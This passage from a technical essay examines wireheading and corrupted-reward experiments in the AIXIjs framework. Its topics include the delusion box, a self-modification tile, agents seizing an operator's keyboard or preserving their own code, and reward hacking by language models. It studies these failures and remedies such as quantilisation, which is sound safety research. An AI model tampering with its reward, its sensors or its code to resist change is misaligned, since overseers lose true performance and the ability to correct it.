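The two experiments used very different numbers of simulations, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would divide all the weights at each step by the weight of an immediate reward. This would leave the agent's preferences unchanged and stop the rewards from shrinking relative to the bonus. If the agent then no longer switched at around step 100, the planner would be responsible for the switch.

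## Wireheading: the tile that rewrites the agent's percepts

In the AIXIjs wireheading demonstration, the planning horizon determines when AIξ abandons its task to interfere with its own reward signal, just as it determined whether AIμ found the large reward in the chain. The term "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and stopped pursuing natural rewards such as food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the measurement of its reward.

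### The delusion box

The demonstration illustrates the delusion box argument of Ring and Orseau, who divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designer cares about, and a box between that world and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment as usual. The other is a program $d_t$ that the box runs on the observation:

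$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t).$$

Here $o^{e}_t$ is what the inner environment sends, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. The box starts with a program that changes nothing. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think a box is likely.

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it does not. Ignoring the box is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest,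 when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects an average of 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. The agent may well switch earlier, because honest work rarely earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. If three observations are enough to satisfy the goal and the real task takes ten steps, the agent will fake success once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction. It makes fewer errors learning that it has a box than learning which complicated world lies behind the box. Once it knows about the box, it can use it to produce a sequence that it predicts perfectly. Only the knowledge-seeking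 agent avoids using the box constantly.

The reward-seeking agent can overwrite only its reward and still see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to human drug use.

An agent with a delusion box may still care a great deal about the world, because the world may be able to change its code. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and consider a case where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report zero reward. The reward-seeking agent can get a reward of 1 at every step while its code stays intact, and gets 0 afterwards, so its best policy is that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and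 Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but it has to learn as well to meet its goal.

*Delusion Box*, a short web entry on the idea, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on reward to train it.

### The self-modification tile

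Aslanides implemented the delusion box as a blue tile in an otherwise ordinary gridworld maze. Once the agent has visited the tile, the program replaces the reward in every percept with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $9\times10^{15}$, compared with 100 from a dispenser.

AIξ explores normally at first, looking for the dispenser. When the blue tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, it stops searching and goes straight to it. From then on, it receives the maximum reward whatever it does, so every action has the same value and the agent has no incentive to do anything useful. Aslanides illustrates this with two pictures of the maze but gives no reward graph or number of runs.

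The tile also stops the agent from learning. The agent can distinguish a dispenser from an empty tile only by its reward, and the reward is now the same everywhere, so the agent could stand on the dispenser for the rest of the simulation without learning that it is there.

The result depends on what the agent's model contains before the agent visits the tile. Aslanides does not name the model class for this demonstration. In his usual class, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, the candidate mazes differ only in the dispenser's position, so a blue tile would be in the same place in all of them. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, confirm that the agent knows the position of everything except the dispenser from the start. The agent therefore does not have to discover that tampering is possible, because it already knows where the tile is and what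 it does. It only has to come close enough for its planner to take the tile into account.

If none of the candidate mazes contained the tile, AIξ would treat it as an empty tile and might step on it by accident. The percept containing the first altered reward would then have zero probability under every candidate, and therefore under the mixture. Bayes' rule divides by that probability, so the agent could not update its beliefs.

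### When the tile is worth more than the search

A simple calculation, which is not Aslanides's, shows how distance, horizon and belief affect the choice. Suppose the tile is $d$ moves away over tiles the agent has already searched, and the agent plans $m$ steps ahead. It gives probability $p$ to the tile working, in which case it gets an altered reward $R$ on arrival and at every later step. If the tile does not work, the agent waits there at −1 per step. Let $V$ be the total it expects over the same $m$ steps from continuing its task. Without discounting, the tile is the better choice if

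$$p>\frac{V+m}{(R+1)(m+1-d)}.$$

The table uses the standard horizon of six steps. An agent still searching 60 possible tiles expects $V$ to be about 16, and one that knows of a dispenser three moves away expects about 298. Each entry is the probability above which the agent goes to the blue tile.

| Moves to the blue tile | $R$ = 100, still searching | $R$ = 100, known dispenser | $R$ = $9\times10^{15}$, known dispenser |
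|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.50 | $6\times10^{-15}$ |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | $8\times10^{-15}$ |
| 6 | 0.22 | Never | $3\times10^{-14}$ |
| 7 | Never | Never | Never |

Aslanides chose a reward so large that the agent's beliefs hardly affect its behaviour. The agent would leave a known dispenser for a tile it was almost certain would do nothing. If the altered reward only matched a dispenser's payout, the agent would sometimes have good reason to stay with its task. A version with $R$ = 100 would be more informative, because the agent's behaviour would depend on its distance from the tile and on its beliefs.

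The bottom row shows that the short horizon protects the agent only until it happens to wander closer to the tile. A tile ten moves away has no effect on an agent that looks six steps ahead. With a horizon of twelve steps and $R$ = 100, an agent that is still searching would go to the tile if it assigned it more than about a 26% chance of working.

The exact AIξ, which has no planning cut-off, would be harder to keep on task. At a discount factor of 0.99, even with $R$ = 100, it would leave a dispenser it was already standing on for a blue tile up to 29 moves away if it were sure the tile worked, because the dispenser gives a reward only three-quarters of the time and the tile gives one at every step.

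The planner also has to find a route to the tile. If the tile is six moves away in a straight line, only one of the 15,625 possible six-step action sequences reaches it. A planner that drew 600 sequences at random would have about a 4% chance of finding it in one decision. If the tile is three moves across and three down in an open grid, 20 sequences reach it, and the chance rises to about 54%. Finding one of them would be enough to determine the agent's choice, because the altered reward is so large that it dominates any average. An agent may therefore pass near the tile without reacting because its planner didn't sample a route to it.

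### Six targets for tampering

Majha and colleagues extended AIXIjs to test other ways of wireheading. They distinguish a dualistic agent, whose actions affect only the state of the world, from a partially embedded one, whose actions can also affect its own percepts or internal parts. They draw each design as a causal diagram, with arrows from each part to the parts it influences. An agent has a reason to tamper with a part only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the agent's reward.

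In their simplest design, the reward comes directly from the state of the world. The agent has a reason to alter the reward signal but not its observations, which do not affect the reward. Their next design adds two functions that a human programs before launch, one that determines the reward for each state and one that determines what the agent observes. The agent now also has a reason to rewrite the reward function so that every state earns the maximum.

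In practice, an agent usually has to calculate its reward from what it observes. This gives it a reason to alter its observations, or the function that produces them. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by turning off its camera.

A designer might try to prevent this by basing the reward on what the robot believes, since closing its eyes should not convince it that the dirt is gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory could give itself whichever belief earns the most reward. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence for that belief. Majha and colleagues think it is unclear whether exact Bayesian updating would allow this kind of tampering.

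They tested four of the six targets, each with its own version of the blue tile, in mazes from 7×7 to 20×20 tiles:

| Target | Effect of visiting the blue tile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward becomes the maximum | Agent wireheads |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum reward | Agent wireheads |
| Observations | The agent seems to be surrounded by dispensers that always pay, wherever it goes | Agent wireheads |
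| Observation function | Every tile looks like a dispenser that always pays | Agent wireheads |
| Beliefs | Not simulated | None |
| Belief-update routine | Not simulated | None |

The reward-signal version is Aslanides's original demonstration. Majha and colleagues add reward graphs for one run with that tile and one without it. They report that their agents did not always detect the opportunity to wirehead, but agents with a long enough planning horizon did so consistently. They do not give the horizons they used or the share of runs in which the agents wireheaded.

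The four results provide less independent support for the taxonomy than they seem to, because the four tiles are nearly the same choice for the planner. It compares plans only by their simulated rewards, and each tile leads to maximum reward everywhere.

A stronger test would offer the observation-altering tile to an agent whose reward comes directly from the state of the world. The taxonomy predicts that this agent would ignore the tile. Majha and colleagues report no such control, so they have tested only the case where the taxonomy predicts tampering.

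They also propose a formal definition, under which an agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if its set of policies differs from that of a dualistic agent in every environment that allows tampering, and "strongly" wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have nothing in common. They acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably tell which agents belong in which group, and that the definition may count desirable behaviour as wireheading, such as an agent improving its own faulty sensors. They conjecture that the only other kind of misalignment is specification gaming, in which the agent exploits flaws in the reward function without tampering with it. Their example is a program that went in circles collecting stray rewards in a boat-racing game and never finished the race.

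### Reward based on beliefs

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world. His agent would predict that editing its memory leaves the room dirty, and would reject the plan. The memory-editing robot in the taxonomy doesn't refute this proposal, because it is rewarded for whatever it believes at the time, so it gets as much reward for falsely believing the room is clean as it would if the room were clean.

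Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, formalize Hibbard's argument as a theorem. They show that, under an assumption about the utility function, an agent whose utility depends on the inner state of its world model will not delude itself to satisfy that utility directly. They also construct an agent that deludes itself because its utility function violates the assumption and assigns high utility to delusion. A designer who uses Hibbard's approach therefore still has to choose the utility function carefully.

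### Does the tile put the tampering in by hand?

As Majha and colleagues explain, the "self-modification tile" replaces the part of the environment's code that generates percepts. The name is misleading, because AIξ keeps the same planner, utility function and rule for updating its beliefs. AIξ models the tile as the entrance to a world where every step earns $9\times10^{15}$ points, so going there is ordinary reward-seeking. The behaviour counts as wireheading only because the designer meant the reward to represent finding the dispenser.

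AIXI and its variants are outside their environments, so they have no way to represent a change to themselves. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue more generally in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent must reason about itself as another physical system, with parts that can change. Aslanides supplied the possibility of tampering by hand and told the agent where to find it, so the demonstration cannot show that such an agent would discover it on its own.

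The objection is right about $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ but too strong for AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment, including many that contain something like a delusion box. An agent outside its environment can represent tampering with its inputs, because the environment produces them.

Cohen and Hutter describe how an agent with a rich enough model class could come to consider wireheading even if no one programmed it to. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards into a computer. One hypothesis is that the reward measures how satisfied the operator is, and another is that it is the number typed on the keyboard. Both predict the same rewards until someone tampers with the keyboard, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which is true. A Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out.

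The more reward the agent gives up to test the keyboard hypothesis, the more strongly it must believe the hypothesis for the test to be worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, control of the keyboard earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent loses ten steps of reward during the attempt and can return to honest work after a failure, the test is worthwhile when it gives the hypothesis a probability above about 42%. If it loses only one step of reward, the threshold is about 4%.

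Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would avoid the test as long as it still considered both hypotheses, because seizing the keyboard would presumably earn very little reward if the operator hypothesis were true.

A commenter on the blog post *failures of an embodied aixi* questions whether AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, fails because it is separate from its environment. In the game under discussion, the agent's own program can change, and the commenter argues that any agent without detailed knowledge of the game might accidentally change itself into something useless. A rival program does better because its designer knew how the game worked, so the comparison does not show that separation caused AIXItl's failure. A designer's knowledge is just as important in the maze, where AIξ makes good use of the blue tile only because its model describes the tile correctly.

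The objection still applies to tampering with the agent's own parts. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes an agent that cares about the real world in the wrong way, which can happen with or without embedding, from one that directly sets the register holding its reward, which requires embedding. The two forms of belief tampering that Majha and colleagues did not simulate resemble the second case. AIXIjs stores the agent's beliefs in the agent, and the environment can affect them only by sending percepts. To simulate belief tampering, a programmer would have to give the environment access to those beliefs and let the planner predict the effects.

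### AIXI inside its own environment

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. They then examine an agent that explains its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. This agent, joint AIXI, uses a universal mixture over the whole history of actions and percepts, whereas AIXI's mixture predicts percepts and takes the actions as given.

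Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about its environment. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. One puts the dispenser on the left and predicts that the agent will go left with probability 0.9. The other puts the dispenser on the right and predicts that the agent will go left with probability 0.1. When joint AIXI goes left, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the dispenser is on the left from 0.5 to 0.9, even before the agent sees anything new. AIξ would leave it at 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter connect joint AIXI's update with evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world it is in.

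They prove that the change can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the rewards it receives falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture always gives the true rewards at least some fixed positive probability, because this environment is one of its candidates.

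The proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, since AIXI-like agents choose actions by a process more complex than any of their hypotheses. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself, so the theorem does not show that it would behave badly in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter also have a positive result. The universal mixture leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions to sum to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes. This would cover a maze where the dispenser always gives a reward, but not the standard AIXIjs maze, where rewards are random. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, though the question is open.

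An embedded agent may also share its world with similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a world containing another AIXI is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything in that class. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a solution called reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and its candidate environments access to the same hypothetical device, a reflective oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so they are unsure how it would handle an agent that improves itself.

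Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is only a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

Joint AIXI, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI all maximise reward, so they would have the same motive as AIξ to visit the blue tile. They might respond differently to a tile that damaged the agent's planner instead of changing its percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses could predict that its actions would become erratic after the visit, but it plans as if it will still choose the best action at every later step, so it could overestimate the value of going there. Self-AIXI estimates its future reward from a prediction of its own behaviour, so in principle it could foresee the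 damage and stay away.

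## Misreported rewards: the corrupted reward experiments

AIξ walks to the blue tile because its model predicts more reward there. But a reward signal can also be wrong without tampering, because of a faulty sensor, a software bug or a badly chosen measure of success. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The boat-racing program that went in circles is another case. The paper treats both cases, along with deliberate wireheading, as one problem: how an agent can earn true reward when the rewards it observes may be false.

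### True reward and observed reward

Their setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The corruption function $C_s$ leaves rewards unchanged in uncorrupted states and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent sees only the observed reward $\hat R$, but its performance depends only on the true reward $\dot R$, so Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward.

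Corrupted rewards are harder to deal with than noisy ones. If a dispenser gives a reward three times in four, its average observed reward converges to the true value over repeated visits. The observed reward in the shower is always 1, so further visits only make the agent more confident in a false value. If doing the intended task gives a reward of 0.9, an agent that maximises observed reward stays in the shower. It doesn't need a concept of a sensor or of tampering to do this, because it would act the same way if the shower really were the best place.

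### The no-free-lunch result

Suppose the class of environments $\mathcal M$ contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi),$$

where $\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)$ is the policy's regret in its worst environment. Even the best policy can only halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

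The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that replaces every true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and adjusts the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both, so any reward it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, the shower may be worth 0 and baking in the kitchen 1, or the reverse, and the agent observes the same rewards in both cases. An agent that spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower loses an average of $f$ per step in the first world and $1-f$ in the second. At least one of these losses must be $1/2$ or more, and an agent that chooses by tossing a coin loses exactly $1/2$ on average in both worlds.

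Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because when the class includes every corruption function, observed reward has no connection to true reward. They therefore assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. The designers may also know that certain states are safe. Finally, they assume that reward is plentiful, meaning that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states not known to be safe have a true reward below $\delta$.

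Two Bayesian agents can still fail under these assumptions. One maximises expected observed reward, as AIξ does, while the other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which both have a worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

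The second agent fails because its evidence is ambiguous. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it believes is best. The class also contains an environment with the same observed rewards, but whose true rewards make that state the worst and the worst-looking state the best. Only two states have to be corrupt for this to happen, and the agent cannot observe the difference.

This is a worst-case result. The second agent, by definition, earns as much true reward as possible on average under its own prior. The worst case matters if agents tend to prefer corrupt states, as the shower and boat race examples suggest.

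### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent walks at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays.

Let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states, none of them known to be safe. At least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$ states should pass the threshold, and at most $q$ of these are corrupt and may be worth nothing. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

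$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

This is largest when $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which gives the bound in the paper:

$$\text{long-run regret per step}\ \le\ 1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2.$$

The table shows the trade-off for 100 states, of which one is corrupt.

| Threshold $\delta$ | States above it | Chance of an honest state | Guaranteed true reward per step |
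|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 50% | 0.49 |

A low threshold admits many mediocre states, while a high one leaves too few honest states to outnumber the corrupt one. At the best threshold, the regret is at most 0.19, or about 0.06 if only 0.1% of states are corrupt.

Adding random actions to an ordinary learner does not have the same effect as quantilising. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1 and many others lead to a corrupt state that reports 1. A learner that prefers the corrupt state will usually land there even when it acts at random. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states instead of among the actions, so it has an even chance of picking the honest one.

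### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues ran their experiment in AIXIjs and added the code to its repository. The grid had 25 states. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile reported a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agents observed their own coordinates, could move or stay put, and discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Each agent had 100 runs of a million cycles.

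The experiment compared three kinds of agent. The Q-learning agent acted at random on 10% of steps. The softmax Q-learning agent chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The quantilising agent had a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each cell gives the average observed reward, then the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
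| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta$ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta$ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta$ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |
| Calculated from the definition | 0.950 / 0.450 | 0.933 / 0.600 | 0.920 / 0.720 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was so high that anyone who monitored only that number would have thought it was the better agent in several of these comparisons. The quantilising agent observed about as much reward but usually earned far more true reward.

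The bottom row gives calculated values. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each admits only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. The agent should therefore choose a goal in half the runs with one goal tile, two-thirds with two and four-fifths with four. The measured results for two and four goal tiles are close to these fractions, and the differences between thresholds in those cases are probably mostly due to chance.

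The results for one goal tile don't match the theory. At $\delta$ = 0.8, the agent earned 0.049 instead of 0.45, a gap too large to be chance over 100 runs. The regret bound assumes plentiful reward, so it doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles give only 0.1. But an earlier step in the proof requires only the number of tiles above the threshold, and it guarantees at least 0.4 here. The program must therefore have differed from the definition in some way that the paper does not explain.

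The averages also obscure large differences between runs. With four goal tiles, an agent that follows the definition has a one-in-five chance of choosing the corrupt tile and then stays there for good. The standard deviation of the quantilising agent's true reward was as high as 0.45, compared with less than 0.01 for Q-learning.

### Simple learners in a universal-agent program

None of these agents approximates AIXI. Q-learning, which Aslanides included alongside the Bayesian agents, has no model of its environment and does not plan ahead. The quantilising agent in the definition is also simple, since it only has to store the reward it observed in each state.

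Q-learning's failure is more convincing than AIξ's in one respect, because Q-learning found the corrupt tile by trial and error, whereas AIξ knew about the blue tile in advance. The false reward was also only 0.1 higher than the true reward of a goal, so the result did not depend on a very large one.

However, the experiment provides no evidence about how a Bayesian agent would handle doubts about its rewards. The theorem covers an agent that treats reward as evidence, but nobody tested one in the grid. AIXIjs could test one with a list of mazes that differ in which tile is corrupt. The agent would need a utility based on true reward, because AIξ would maximise observed reward even if it knew which tile was corrupt.

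Larger learning systems show a similar gap between measured and intended performance. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. They report that every model exploited flaws in its instructions at a non-negligible rate in most settings. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls such behaviour in coding tasks a well-documented problem in frontier models.

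### Checking one reward against another

Everitt and colleagues also propose giving the agent better data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other source to check a false report against. A robot that could ask someone in the kitchen about the value of showering could compare the answer with the reward it observes in the shower.

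"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With one corrupt state, three observing states are enough, because the two uncorrupted ones form a majority. The agent that maximises expected true reward then has a regret per step that goes to zero. Human evaluations given in a safe laboratory could meet this condition, as could stories that describe many situations. Learning from a supervisor's actions may not, because those actions mainly provide information about nearby states. The AIXIjs experiment did not test this approach.

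### Value reinforcement learning

A year earlier, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter had proposed a way to keep agents from deliberately tampering with their rewards. Their agent assumes that an unknown utility function $u$ gives each state its true value, and uses rewards as evidence about what $u$ is.

An agent that treats reward as evidence about its utility function can still choose to rig its sensor. Suppose a chess-playing agent gives a weight of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent should stay neutral. But if it loses and makes its sensor report 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent can foresee that it will then be certain losing is worth 1, so it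 prefers to lose and rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, their agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward.

The constraint compares two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the total weight of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent may take an action only if

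$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. In the chess example, the rigged sensor reports 1 with certainty, while $C$ gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the agent may not rig it.

With this constraint, the value of an action $a$ reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s$, and $C(u)$ is the current weight of $u$. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. It still learns from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

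The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and that at least one action is always permitted. To justify learning from the observed reward, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately falsifies it.

The experiment ran in a Python notebook, not in AIXIjs. Its toy world had 20 states, made by combining five situations with four sensor settings: honest, reversed, always −3 and always 3. There were ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent needed two states known to be honest to work out its weights for the utility functions. In most versions of the test, the constraint limited it to states with an honest sensor. Both agents could move directly to any state, so the experiment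 tested the constraint but not whether an agent could learn this way over time.

### Objections to both remedies

Value reinforcement learning is weakest where rewards are false by accident. A robot that has never been in the shower may have no reason to expect a false reward there, so its two predictions agree and the constraint allows it to enter. It then observes a reward of 1 and concludes that showering is valuable. The constraint can also miss a broken sensor. Every utility function assigns 0 to the neutral chess position, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint there.

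Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their agent could delude itself by accident, or that someone else could tamper with its rewards. They argue that self-delusion usually takes deliberate effort and has a downside, so an agent with no incentive to delude itself is unlikely to do so. This is plausible for rewiring a sensor but less so for the shower. Their later paper, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), sorts sources of misalignment by type and describes remedies for each.

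Quantilisation doesn't depend on why a reward is false, but it needs states with accurate high rewards to outnumber those with corrupt high rewards. In the shorter conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues accept that losses may be much larger when this condition fails, but they think the added robustness can sometimes justify that risk. Whether the condition holds also depends on how a designer divides the world into states. If each position in the shower is a separate state, one broken sensor produces many corrupt states.

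The opening random walk is also a problem because it is safe only in a world without traps. It would take the agent onto Aslanides's blue tile, after which every reward would be false. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case where an agent's actions change the corruption function, as happens with a delusion box.

When an agent cannot earn reward by staying in one state, it has to choose among policies instead. Many high-scoring policies may be different routes to the same corrupt state, so picking among them at random is not enough. Everitt and colleagues define an agent that picks among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. This agent must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and there are about $3\times10^{17}$ such policies with 25 states and five actions. They describe the agent as a theoretical tool and leave a practical version to future research.

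Taylor's original proposal avoids the random walk by starting from demonstrations. The agent ranks them by measured reward and imitates one at random from the top fraction $p$, so it chooses any behaviour at most $1/p$ times as often as the demonstrators did. If a harmful trick appears in one demonstration in 1,000, an agent that imitates the top 10% uses it at most 1% of the time. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, one participant objects that all the teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can. Another replies that the argument must also assume that teachers care somewhat about true performance.

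*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the error. The guarantee holds if measured reward may overstate true performance but cannot understate it by more than a known amount. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. The demonstrators' average may then look acceptable because large hidden benefits cancel out large hidden harms, and the agent may select only the harmful behaviour.

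Carey tested quantilisation on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. It earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three. It did substantially better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when it imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. It did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. Carey points out that the programs had only a sample of demonstrations and could at best approximate the behaviour the theorem describes.

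## What a small demonstration can and cannot establish

Carey's programs only approximated the behaviour that the quantilisation theorem describes, and every agent in AIXIjs has a similar gap between theorem and program. Aslanides and colleagues make modest claims for their AIXIjs experiments, writing that the results "qualitatively illustrate some properties of the resulting policies". Aslanides had claimed slightly more in his thesis a year earlier, where he listed among his contributions data that "validates and illustrates several theoretical results".

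It is more accurate to say that the experiment illustrates the theory than that it validates it. A theorem doesn't need experimental support, and a run of 200 cycles could not contradict a theorem about behavior in the limit. If the Kullback-Leibler agent had stayed at the noise tile, despite the proof that noise gives it no utility, the natural conclusion would have been that the planner or the code was at fault.

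### What a demonstration is good for

A demonstration gives readers an instance they can check. Anyone who doubts that an agent can prefer watching noise to exploring can run the noise demonstration, read the line of code that calculates the utility and change the settings. One instance can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that an agent seeking improbable percepts will always explore, but it cannot show how often such an agent would get stuck watching noise.

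To write an agent as a program, the programmer also has to decide what its definition means. For the MDL agent, an environment "compatible" with the history could be one that is still possible or one that is still reasonably likely. The thesis lists a version with a softer rule as future work.

Some effects appear only when the program runs. The optimality proof for Thompson sampling assumes perfect planning, but in the maze the agent could plan only six steps ahead, which made it useless whenever it sampled a hypothesis that placed the dispenser far away. Such effects matter to anyone building this kind of agent, because a real one would also have a limited planner.

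The educational case is the easiest to accept. Aslanides writes that he expects the software to be useful at least to students and researchers learning the fundamentals. A newcomer can easily see the difference between unlikely and impossible by changing θ from 0.75 to 1 and watching the MDL agent stop waiting and start searching.

### What weakens the evidence

Aslanides himself points out many of the weaknesses in his experiments. He says he placed the noise tile adversarially and accidentally built a maze in which Thompson sampling does poorly. He also chose to hide the dispenser's location, rather than the layout or the agent's starting position, because this made the most interesting demonstrations. That is a good reason for a teaching tool, but it means visitors see settings chosen because they produce interesting behavior.

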